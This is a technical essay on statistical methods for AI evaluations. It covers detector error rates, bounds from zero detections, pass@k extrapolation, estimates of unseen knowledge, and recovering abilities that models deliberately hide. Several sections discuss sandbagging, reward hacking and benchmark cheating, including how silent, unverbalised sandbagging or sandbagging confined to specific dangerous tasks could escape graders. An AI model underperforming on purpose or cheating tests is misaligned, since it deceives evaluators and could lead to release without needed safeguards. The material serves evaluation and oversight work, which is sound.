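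Giving more patients the definitive test didn't help when almost none of the low scorers got it. The 95% intervals then contained the true value only 67% of the time, even with 60% of patients tested. They contained it 93% of the time when just 10% were tested but low scorers had a reasonable chance of being included. Evaluators who have already read every flagged transcript should therefore use their remaining time to read unflagged ones. They can read more of those that scored just below the detector's threshold, as long as they sample at known rates and weight the results accordingly.

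Running a better detector over the same transcripts also reveals missed cases. In March 2026, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The new detector found 3 unintended solutions that the old one had missed in the best single-agent results, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found 9, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. These corrections are small, but they give only a minimum for what the old detector missed, because both detectors may overlook some cases.

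### The sandbagging check on Claude Opus 4.6

Checking only the transcripts a detector flags is riskier when the concern is sandbagging, because missing it does more harm. If a model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it without the safeguards it needs.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. They came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version without refusal training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each transcript a sandbagging score, which covered refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model had considered these, and a score out of 10 for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses if the sandbagging score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

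This design can find a model that writes in its reasoning that it will answer wrongly on purpose. The low threshold for human review also makes it less likely that reviewers missed an obvious case because the grader gave it a middling grade. But the system card doesn't give the number of flagged transcripts or describe anyone reading the unflagged ones, so b in the Begg–Greenes formula is unknown. The check also confirmed no cases, so it can't provide an estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

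There is some reason to worry about that sensitivity. In a separate experiment in the same system card, Sonnet 4.5 gave transcripts more lenient safety scores when told that Claude had written them, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed very little of this favouritism. The experiment didn't cover sandbagging grades, but it suggests that Sonnet 4.5 is the less cautious choice of grader.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help less with sandbagging than with cheating. A careful reader can usually see that an agent copied the answer from a hidden file, but silent sandbagging may look exactly like an honest mistake.

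Anthropic therefore also looked for falling scores, because a model that had developed sandbagging during training might have done worse on some tasks as training went on. Of about 200 tasks with enough data, 8 showed a marked drop between an earlier version and a later one. Anthropic attributed three of the drops to refusals, which the helpful-only version did not share, and three others to reward hacking near the maximum score or a quirk in short contexts. It had no clear explanation for the other two, both on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, but a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

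This second check complements the first because it doesn't rely on the model revealing anything in its text. It would still miss sandbagging that was present from the earliest version tested, or a model whose real ability rose while its scores stayed flat. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily escape its checks, but thinks current models would be unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so.

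### What zero detections prove

A search that finds nothing can still put an upper limit on how common something is. Let θ be the true share of sandbagging runs and s the sensitivity of the whole search, including the human review. Each run then has a chance θ × s of producing a confirmed case. If the runs are independent and reviewers dismiss all false alarms, the chance of finding nothing in n runs is

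(1 − θs)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nθs).

This falls to 5% when nθs is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on θ is about

3 / (n × s).

For 1,000 runs and a sensitivity of 0.8, the limit is 0.375%, or about 4 runs in 1,000. If the true share were higher, a search with this sensitivity would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

The limit is only as accurate as the value of s, which has to come from another source. METR's 78% detection rate on MALT, for example, comes mostly from instructed sandbagging. If a real sandbagging model mentioned its intention in only 10% of the runs in which it sandbagged, and the grader caught 80% of those mentions, the overall sensitivity would be 0.08 and the limit would rise to 3.75%. If the model mentioned it in 1% of those runs, the limit would be about 37%. Anthropic argues that models would "sometimes" reveal their intentions, and the limit depends heavily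 on how often they do.

The number of runs can also overstate how much was tested. If 1,000 transcripts come from ten runs at each of 100 tasks, and the model sandbags in either all ten runs at a task or none, the effective sample size is 100. The upper limit on the share of tasks affected is then about 3%, even with a good detector.

The limit also applies only to the average across the whole sample. Anthropic's 1,000 transcripts came from four versions of the model. If 250 had come from the final version, the limit for that version alone would be 1.5% at a sensitivity of 0.8. If only 10 had come from the most dangerous task, the limit for that task would be about 32%. A model with a reason to hide one ability might well sandbag only on tasks that test it.

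### Three detectors and no answer key

Sandbagging and other properties that experts can't agree on may have no trusted labels. Evaluators can then run several detectors on the same transcripts and try to infer the error rates from how often the detectors agree. If the detectors' errors are independent, so that one detector's mistake on a transcript doesn't make another's more likely, the detectors agree more often than chance only because they all respond to the transcript's true label.

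Three detectors are enough. Each transcript gets one of eight patterns of flags, from none to all three. The patterns' shares add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share θ, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two detectors would provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

Matching the counts doesn't guarantee a solution, but here one can be written down. Let p₁ be the share of transcripts that detector 1 flags, and let c₁₂ be the share that detectors 1 and 2 both flag, minus p₁ × p₂. If their errors are independent,

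c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) J₁J₂,

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as before. The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Let x₁ be 1 if detector 1 flags a transcript and 0 if it doesn't, and let t be the average of (x₁ − p₁)(x₂ − p₂)(x₃ − p₃) over all transcripts. Then

t = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J₁J₂J₃.

Dividing t by the square root of c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃ cancels the three Js and leaves

r = (1 − 2θ) / √(θ(1 − θ)),

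which has one solution for θ. The evaluator has to assume that the detectors are all better than chance. Otherwise the same data would fit a world in which every label is reversed.

Suppose three detectors each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and 1,000 of 10,000 runs contain cheating. On average, all three detectors flag 513 runs, exactly two flag 448, exactly one flags 1,314 and none flags 7,724. These counts give r = 2.67, and therefore θ = 10%, without anyone reading a transcript.

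Evaluators usually fit such models by repeatedly refining a guess, a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene applied to this problem in 1979. Evaluators start with the majority vote as a provisional label for each transcript and estimate every detector's error rates from those labels. They then use the error rates to recalculate how likely each transcript is to be a true case, giving more weight to the better detectors, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

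Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two detectors are enough if there are two groups of transcripts with different true shares. Each group provides three numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns (two true shares and four error rates). The method requires each detector's error rates to be the same in both groups. This is doubtful if an evaluator splits the runs into easy and hard tasks, because cheating on a long, complicated task may be harder to spot.

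### Shared blind spots

All these methods fail if the detectors make the same mistakes. In the example with 10,000 runs, suppose another 1,000 of the runs contain a subtle kind of cheating that all three detectors flag only as often as honest runs. The true share of cheating runs is now 20%, and each detector's sensitivity is 42.5%. The flag counts don't change, so the method still gives a share of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot would not reveal the problem.

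*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports data that show how far models' errors can be from independent. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 chatbot responses, 65.0% of which experts had judged toxic. If the three models' errors had been independent, about 4.5% of the toxic responses would have been missed by all three. The actual share was 14.2%.

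Applying the three-detector formula to the published shares of the eight patterns gives a toxic share of about 51%, well below the experts' 65%. It also puts GPT-4's sensitivity at about 97%, when the true figure was 79.5%. The method largely counts toxic responses as harmless if no model flagged them. The formula fits seven unknowns to seven independent shares, so the fit is perfect and an evaluator could not have detected the error from the models' labels alone.

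The pattern is stronger in *Beyond Consensus*, in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Human experts had marked the feedback that six of the models had generated as valid or invalid. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had independently caught 20% of it, all 14 would have missed only about 4%.

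Voting can't fix errors that every model makes. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback that at least four models classified as invalid raised this to 30.9%, but choosing four as the threshold required human labels.

The study also tried to estimate each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's error rates by fitting them to a table of how often each judge approved each model's feedback. Although the table has 196 entries for 42 unknowns, the largest error without human labels was 15.8 percentage points.

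Approval rates alone can't separate the quality of the feedback from the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid feedback and catches 20% of invalid feedback. If 10% of a model's feedback is invalid, the judge rejects 5.6% of all its feedback. A judge that approves the same share of valid feedback but catches 36% of invalid feedback would also reject 5.6% if only 5% were invalid. Halving the invalid share for every model and adjusting every judge's catch rate in the same way leaves every approval rate unchanged, so adding models or judges doesn't help. Recording which items each pair of judges both rejected would add information, but using it would require assumptions about how their errors are related.

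### What outside calibration restores

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if the errors may be related to each other in any way, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whatever the pattern of flags, because the flags could have nothing to do with the truth. Assuming that true cases get at least as many flags as other transcripts doesn't help, because the two groups could still get equally many. The result applies both to several models and to one model asked the same question many times. In practice, asking one model repeatedly is the weaker option, because its answers are especially likely to share the same mistakes.

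Trusted labels from outside the test restore some information. Suppose a calibration sample shows that a detector's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and the detector flags a share p of the runs. Then the true share θ satisfies

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a.

The upper limit assumes no false alarms and the lowest allowed sensitivity, while the lower limit assumes no missed cases and the most false alarms allowed. These limits are wider than a Rogan–Gladen estimate because they treat the error rates as minimum standards instead of exact values. They don't assume that detectors make independent errors.

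For the toxic responses, GPT-4's measured error rates gave a range of 49.7% to 70.7%, which contains the experts' 65.0%. Allowing for sampling error in the calibration widened the range to 46.8–74.4%. Adding the two weaker models didn't narrow it. In *Beyond Consensus*, expert labels for one model's feedback reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

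The calibration sample has to include cases that the detectors miss. In the example with the hidden kind of cheating, each detector flags 12.5% of runs. An evaluator who measured sensitivity only on the kind of cheating that detectors can find would get 0.8, and the estimated range for the cheating rate would be 7.9% to 15.6%, which excludes the true 20%. If people read a random sample of runs and recognised both kinds of cheating, they would measure a sensitivity of about 0.43. The range would then be about 8% to 29%, which is wide but includes 20%.

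## Can abilities that never appeared in the transcripts be estimated?

Trusted labels help evaluators describe the recorded runs more accurately, but a model may have abilities that it showed in none of them. It may succeed at a task too rarely for a few attempts to include a success, have learned facts that the test never drew out, or deliberately underperform. The ability is harder to estimate in each successive case because the recorded runs contain less evidence of it.

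### Success within k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. It matters most when each attempt is easy to check, as with code that has automatic tests or an attack that an intruder can repeat until it works.

If a model has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. It is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. The obvious alternative is to take the success rate of 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.672. That method is too low on average.

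The formula works only up to k = n, because it relies on choosing k attempts from the n recorded. It also gives zero whenever c is zero, but that doesn't mean the model can't do the task. If a model fails all of 100 attempts, its success rate could still be about 3% (the 95% upper limit), and at that rate another 100 attempts would very probably include a success. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail all 100 attempts nine times out of ten, yet it would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a model has at most a 10% chance of solving a task within 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 28,000 attempts with no successes.

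### Why more tasks can't replace more attempts

Evaluators who can't afford that many attempts might hope to learn from a large number of tasks instead. Suppose a model makes two attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. It succeeds twice on 400 tasks, once on 200 and never on the other 400. At least two very different benchmarks would produce these counts:

| Make-up of the 1,000 tasks | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@20 |
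|---|---|---|---|
| 375 always solved, 625 solved 20% of the time | 60% | 68% | 99.3% |
| 375 never solved, 625 solved 80% of the time | 60% | 62% | 62.5% |

A million tasks with two attempts each would not distinguish the two cases, but a third attempt at each task would. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. For k greater than n, pass@k also depends on higher powers of p, so a range of values usually fits the data. Here the range for pass@20 is exactly 62.5% to 99.3%. If the two attempts had agreed on every task, however, only one value would fit, because the model would have to solve each task always or never, making pass@k the same for every k.

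Singh and Singh measured how wide the range is in practice, using public data in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 problems. They calculated what an evaluator with only 16 or 64 attempts per problem could have concluded about the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Test and model size | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
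|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70 billion | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 70 billion | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70 billion | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 64 attempts the ranges are narrow, but they assume an unlimited supply of similar problems. A real benchmark of about 130 problems adds sampling error. Singh and Singh also give a deliberately crude 95% interval that allows for this error. For the smaller model on MATH, with 16 attempts per problem, the interval's upper limit is typically about 42%.

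### Forecasting beyond the data

A single forecast requires an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that they follow a beta distribution. Its two parameters, α and β, can place most tasks near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle. The researchers choose the values that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. The forecast is then

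pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. In the 1,000-task example, α and β both come out at 1/3, and the curve reproduces the counts exactly. It forecasts a pass@20 of 81%, about halfway between the two extremes. The counts themselves give no reason to prefer 81% to either of them.

Kazdan and colleagues also direct more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes. A model that solves one task 25% of the time and another 75% of the time will almost certainly solve both within 1,000 attempts, so further attempts at those tasks reveal little.

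They tested the method on mathematics, programming and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which "success" means getting the model to comply. From small samples, they forecast pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts, then compared the forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets. A common older method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs. The researchers could not easily tell how much of the improvement on real data came from the choice of tasks to retry.

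These are good results, but the fitted curve can still fail badly. Singh and Singh fitted the same kind of curve to 64 attempts per problem. For the smaller model, it understated ability on MATH, predicting that 8.7% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts when the best estimate was 6.6%. It overstated ability on GSM8K, where it predicted 0.001%, at least 85 times too low. The model solved one GSM8K problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to the 126 easier problems implies that problems this hard almost never occur.

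Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, so their method doesn't account for an agent that reads an error message and tries something else, or an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last refusal. Its forecasts may well be too low in both cases. Researchers also can't use 10,000 attempts to test forecasts about much rarer events, which matter to a company whose models handle billions of conversations. Forecasts are better supported when they cover no more attempts than researchers can check, as when Jiang and colleagues used the method to predict success in up to ten attempts under a token limit.

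Singh and Singh recommend running at least k attempts per task where possible. Otherwise, evaluators should publish the range of values consistent with the data alongside any forecast, and report how well the forecasting method predicted held-out attempts.

### Knowledge that hasn't come up yet

Estimating knowledge is harder because there is often no list of tasks. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 times to name a mathematical theorem, and 60 theorems come up exactly once. The chance that the next theorem will be one the model hasn't named yet is about 60/500, or 12%, using an estimate that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

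The reason is that an answer picked at random from the 500 is new compared with the other 499 only if it came up once, and 12% of the answers did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, for any mix of answers, the error is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N) with 95% confidence, where N is the number of independent answers. That is 23 percentage points for 500 answers and 2.3 points for 50,000. Typical errors should be much smaller than this worst case.

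The evaluator also has to recognise when two answers are the same. Otherwise, "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" would count as two singletons and make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by wording, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds on the chance of a new answer.

A 12% chance of a new answer doesn't show how many unseen theorems there are. Ecologists have the same problem with species. In the 1940s, a naturalist named Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell how statisticians estimated what two more years would bring:

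118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

Good and George Toulmin gave the general formula in 1956. If nₛ is the number of species caught s times, and the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the expected number of new species is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − … .

This works well for t up to 1, but beyond that the later terms become far too large. Corbet caught six species 15 times each. For four more years of trapping, t is 2, and those six species alone would add 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608, to the estimate.

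Smoothed versions of the formula shrink the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that these versions can predict up to a value of t roughly proportional to the logarithm of the sample size n, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible population. The worst-case squared error, as a share of the largest possible value, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/t).

### How many theorems does a model know?

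In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a smoothed formula to nine language models and called the method KnowSum. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against reference sources, merged different names for the same item, and estimated how many more theorems and diseases would appear in 100 times as many answers. The table shows five of the models.

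| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems came up only once or twice. Li, Xin and colleagues say that models typically express 20–50% of what they know, but in their own theorem counts, seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

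The published totals depend on a very long extrapolation, to a new sample 100 times as large as the old one. The researchers validated KnowSum by hiding part of the data and predicting what it contained, and the predictions were close for new samples one, two and three times as large. With 600,000 theorem answers, the expression n^(−1/t) is about 0.01 for a factor of 3 and 0.88 for a factor of 100. Always guessing half the maximum would give an error of at most 0.25, so the theory offers no assurance for a factor of 100.

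They chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates level off at about 80. This leveling off is weak evidence that the model's knowledge is running out, because the formula levels off by construction. For most models, the formula uses only theorems that came up eight times or fewer. Each theorem seen once then adds 7.6 to the estimate at a factor of 80 and 7.7 at a factor of 100, and can never add more than 8.

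The samples are also probably not independent, because a model that lists 20 theorems at once usually avoids repeats and may group related ones. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that this kind of dependence adds a separate error, even for samples no larger than the original.

The last row of the table suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet knows a sixth as many theorems as Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, which is hard to believe. Claude probably kept naming the same famous ones. KnowSum estimates how many theorems a model would eventually name in response to a particular prompt, and the researchers found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed count and the estimated total. Claude might show that it knows an obscure theorem perfectly well if someone asked about it directly. The researchers also acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding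 it.

### When the model holds back

The methods for rare successes and unseen knowledge both predict what more runs of the same kind would show. They don't predict how the model would behave under different conditions. Suppose a model can solve a dangerous task 80% of the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises all 10,000 runs as tests and fails every one, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 0.03%. That limit applies only to runs in which the model recognises a test. Similarly, Good and Turing's method can't account for a topic that the model never volunteers, because the topic produces no singletons.

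Weak elicitation causes the same error without any intent to deceive. A model may fail every run because the prompt is confusing or because it lacks a tool it needs. The evaluator then has no runs with a clear prompt or the needed tool, so positivity fails and there is nothing to reweight. If the observed successes were genuine, the success rate under the best conditions could be anything from the highest observed rate to 100%.

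Even a lower bound can be too high if the evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score. If ten prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator runs each one 100 times, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, just by chance. Scoring the winning prompt on a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

### What stronger elicitation adds

Better instructions can increase a model's effort or prevent it from misreading the task. Tools let it run code, look things up and keep notes, but the measured ability then belongs to the model and its tools together. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) can undo a learned habit of failing or refusing.

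The gains can be large, as they were for the coding model in *GVS5H* when it could work in several rounds, and for GPT-4o in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* when it had a higher token limit. Nobody could have predicted either gain from the lower score alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* makes the general point that pass rates don't show whether more engineering would help, or how much each extra unit of effort would add.

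In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether elicitation can recover a deliberately hidden ability. A red team fine-tuned five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers verify the hidden ability. The other three kept their abilities but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to find the two sandbaggers.

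The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Examples from other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

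The blue team still classified only two of the five correctly, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do, since the higher score is the better lower bound either way. Training on one example is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, but training on thousands could well do so. The evaluator could check for this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill.

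The method is also limited in practice because outside testers often can't fine-tune a commercial model, and nobody can supply a correct example for a task that no person or other model has solved. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to elicit abilities from a model with a password than from one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

### When does failure suggest inability?

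If good elicitation fails, the model is less likely to have the ability, but how much less depends on how often the elicitation would have worked. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the elicitation reveals it if it is there. If a model without the ability never passes, then after a failure the probability is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + 1 − h].

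If there is initially a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and s is the probability that elicitation would reveal the ability if the model had it, a failure lowers that chance to 4% when s is 0.9, but only to 18% when s is 0.5. An evaluator who reports only that "extensive elicitation found nothing" leaves out s, so readers can't tell how much to lower their estimate.

The natural way to estimate s is to try the method on models with a known hidden ability. In the final round of Taylor and colleagues' game, fine-tuning worked on both of the sandbaggers, but a method that works only 22% of the time would also succeed on both about once in 20 tries. If s were 0.22, a failure would lower the probability only from 30% to 25%. The researchers say they tested too few models to give statistical guarantees. A convincing estimate would need dozens of models that hide their abilities in different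 ways, and some reason to think a real sandbagger would resemble them.

Evaluators can also check whether more work on prompts and tools still raises the score. If each extra week adds ten points, another week will probably raise the score further. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit, though a password-locked model's score would also stay flat until someone found the right example. Another test is to give the model the correct solution to every step but one and see whether it can complete the missing step. Failure at an essential step suggests that the model lacks the skill, unless it is sandbagging on that step too.

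Even a strong result of this kind applies only to the effort that produced it. Evaluators can report that the model failed in 1,000 attempts after fine-tuning on 16 correct examples, and others can test that claim and compare the effort with the resources of a likely attacker. No number of failed runs can establish that the model is incapable of the task, because someone might later try a different prompt, tool or training method.

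## What must be recorded for a later correction to be possible?

Corrections for capped runs, blocked answers and detector errors all depend on knowing how each run ended and what happened to its transcript afterwards. Software can save most of this in a few bytes during the run. If it doesn't, the evaluator may have to guess or rerun the whole test.

### What two studies could not recover

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The software kept only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on the script. Of the 4,128 answers that a judge model later graded, 554 (13.4%) are exactly as long as the cutoff, so they are almost certainly incomplete.

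The models' token limits also varied, mostly between 200 and 2,048. The software saved neither the number of tokens used nor the stop reason, a provider's code for why a model stopped writing. A saved answer of exactly 300 characters could therefore be the start of a finished answer or of one that the token limit had also cut short. As Pall acknowledges, nobody can measure truncation by the token limit from the released data.

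As a partial check, Pall looked only at the 190 questions on which every model's saved answer was shorter than its character cutoff. The model that came last under strict text matching still came last. This is good evidence that the character cutoff didn't cause its low rank, but weaker evidence that token limits didn't, because a model can use up its tokens on hidden reasoning and return only a few visible words, well below the cutoff.

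Pall also found that the software had shortened some texts before showing them to the judge. The fuller text was still on file, so the judge could use it to grade 449 affected answers again. This changed 52 verdicts, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (Nguyen, Tieu et al., 2026) compares the length of English and Norwegian answers. Most of the models had a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the software didn't save stop reasons. To identify truncated answers, the researchers looked for missing closing punctuation and found 110 answers without it, about 70% of them in Norwegian. Norwegian text takes more tokens per word, so it reaches a token limit sooner.

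Missing final punctuation is a sign of truncation, but its error rates are unknown. A complete answer may end in a list without a full stop, and a token limit may cut an answer just after a full stop. False alarms seem likely for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 21 flagged answers, because its limit was 2,000 tokens and its answers to English prompts averaged only 126 words in Norwegian and 171 in English. Counting the tokens in each saved answer would have been a better check, though it requires each model's own tokenizer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only a rerun with a higher limit and logged stop reasons could rule out an effect of truncation on their results.

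### Fields worth saving

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Stop reason | Counting the missing outcomes and calculating worst-case bounds |
| Limit on tokens, time, steps or cost | Combining runs that had different limits |
| Tokens and time used | Estimating competing risks, and recalculating scores for a lower limit |
| Filter events and when they occurred | Separating blocked runs from failures, and rerunning them if the filter changes |
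| Model that wrote each message | Separating a new model's score from its fallback's |
| Every attempt, with the reason for any exclusion | Applying a different rule to cheating or incomplete runs |
| Detector's version, instructions, score and label | Using the right error rates, and trying a different threshold |
| How reviewers chose each transcript | Weighting the reviewed transcripts to represent the rest |

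The stop reason should show who or what stopped the run, because competing-risks methods can't treat a run that an operator abandoned the same way as one that reached a preset limit. A server crash needs its own label because the agent may have caused it.

All these records need a common run number so that they can be matched. For instance, an evaluator who saved Claude Code's answers without its separate log entries would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

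CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard cheating runs by hand when cheating is rare. It would be safer to mark them as excluded and leave them in the file. Anyone who disagrees with the exclusion can then recalculate the score.

Evaluators should also save the full transcript where they can, because a fixed list of fields covers only the problems they thought of in advance. After people discovered that agents on SWE-bench could look up later versions of the code, they used its public log archive to check how much this had affected the published results. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running the test with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify either setting.

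### Correct the old runs or make new ones?

Sometimes the record is good enough to show that a correction won't help. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested whether five small open models did better on the published wording of a question than on new wordings, which could mean the models had seen the question in training. The researchers used 200 school mathematics problems, each in three wordings, and limited answers to 320 tokens. This limit cut off many answers, so they reran the test with a limit of 768.

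| Model | Cut off at 320 tokens | Score at 320 | Cut off at 768 tokens | Score at 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7% | 47.5% | 0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% | 71.0% | 0% | 93.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 72.0% | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 14.5% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 48.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 82.0% | 0% | 87.5% |

(The scores are for the published wording, and the cut-off rates cover all three wordings.)

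For the last three models, Opoku and Banahene first tried to correct the original results. For OLMo, dropping every problem with a truncated answer left only 120 of the 200 problems and changed the model's advantage on the published wording from +1.5 points to −0.8. Worst-case bounds put that advantage anywhere between −24.5 and +25.8 points. Even for Phi-3-mini, which had the fewest truncated answers, the bounds were −9.8 and +12.5 points. They concluded that only a rerun could resolve the question.

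The rerun raised both Qwen models' scores by 22 points but hardly changed the comparison between wordings. None of the five models did clearly better on the published wording at either limit. A limit that badly distorts a score may therefore have little effect on a comparison if it affects both sides about equally.

The higher token limit may not explain the whole increase, because the rerun also used a new program to extract the answers. The old program expected a set phrase that the Qwen models rarely wrote, and the new one also accepted boxed answers. Applying the new program to the saved 320-token answers would separate the two effects without any new runs.

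Opoku and Banahene logged each rerun as an amendment before starting it and reported the results beside the original ones. Without such records, an evaluator could keep changing the settings and replacing the old score until the result looked right. For the second set of reruns, Opoku and Banahene decided in advance that at most 1% of answers could be truncated. SmolLM2's rerun exceeded this limit, so they labelled it only partly successful.

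The rerun worked well because the researchers had recorded the exact version of each model and could still download it. The models also always chose the most probable next token, so a rerun should retrace each old answer and then continue past the point where it stopped. If a model samples tokens at random, a rerun produces a different answer, which is fine for estimating a pass rate but doesn't show how the original run would have ended.

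Reruns are much less reliable with models on other companies' servers. When Pall repeated the Indian test with a 512-token limit and full records, one of the 12 models was no longer open to new users, and five others had to be run through a different service. Ten models' scores changed by no more than 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from 75.1% to 85.7%. The original test had given that model a higher limit of 2,048 tokens, so a more generous limit can't explain the rise. Pall suggests that the cause may be the removal of the character cutoff or a change in how the provider ran the model, but can't tell which.

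It makes sense to calculate bounds from the old runs first, since this takes almost no effort and may settle the question. If it doesn't, a rerun is better as long as the same model is still available. Otherwise the evaluator has to rely on the original records.

### How many unflagged transcripts should reviewers read?

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 runs for cheating, and reviewers read all 500 and confirm 400. To avoid verification bias, they also need to read a random sample of the other 9,500. They expect about 2% of these to be missed cases and want to estimate the overall share of cheating to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. If b is the expected share of missed cases among the unflagged runs, the required sample is

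n = 1.96² × 0.95² × b(1 − b) / 0.01².

The 0.95 is the share of runs that the detector didn't flag. With b at 2%, the reviewers need to read about 680 transcripts, which takes 113 hours at ten minutes each. If b were 5%, they would need to read about 1,650, so a small pilot sample to estimate b is worthwhile.

Suppose the reviewers read 680 transcripts and find 14 cases of cheating. The detector then missed an estimated 196 cases, so the estimated overall share of cheating is 6.0% and the detector's estimated sensitivity is 67%. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 55% to 77%.

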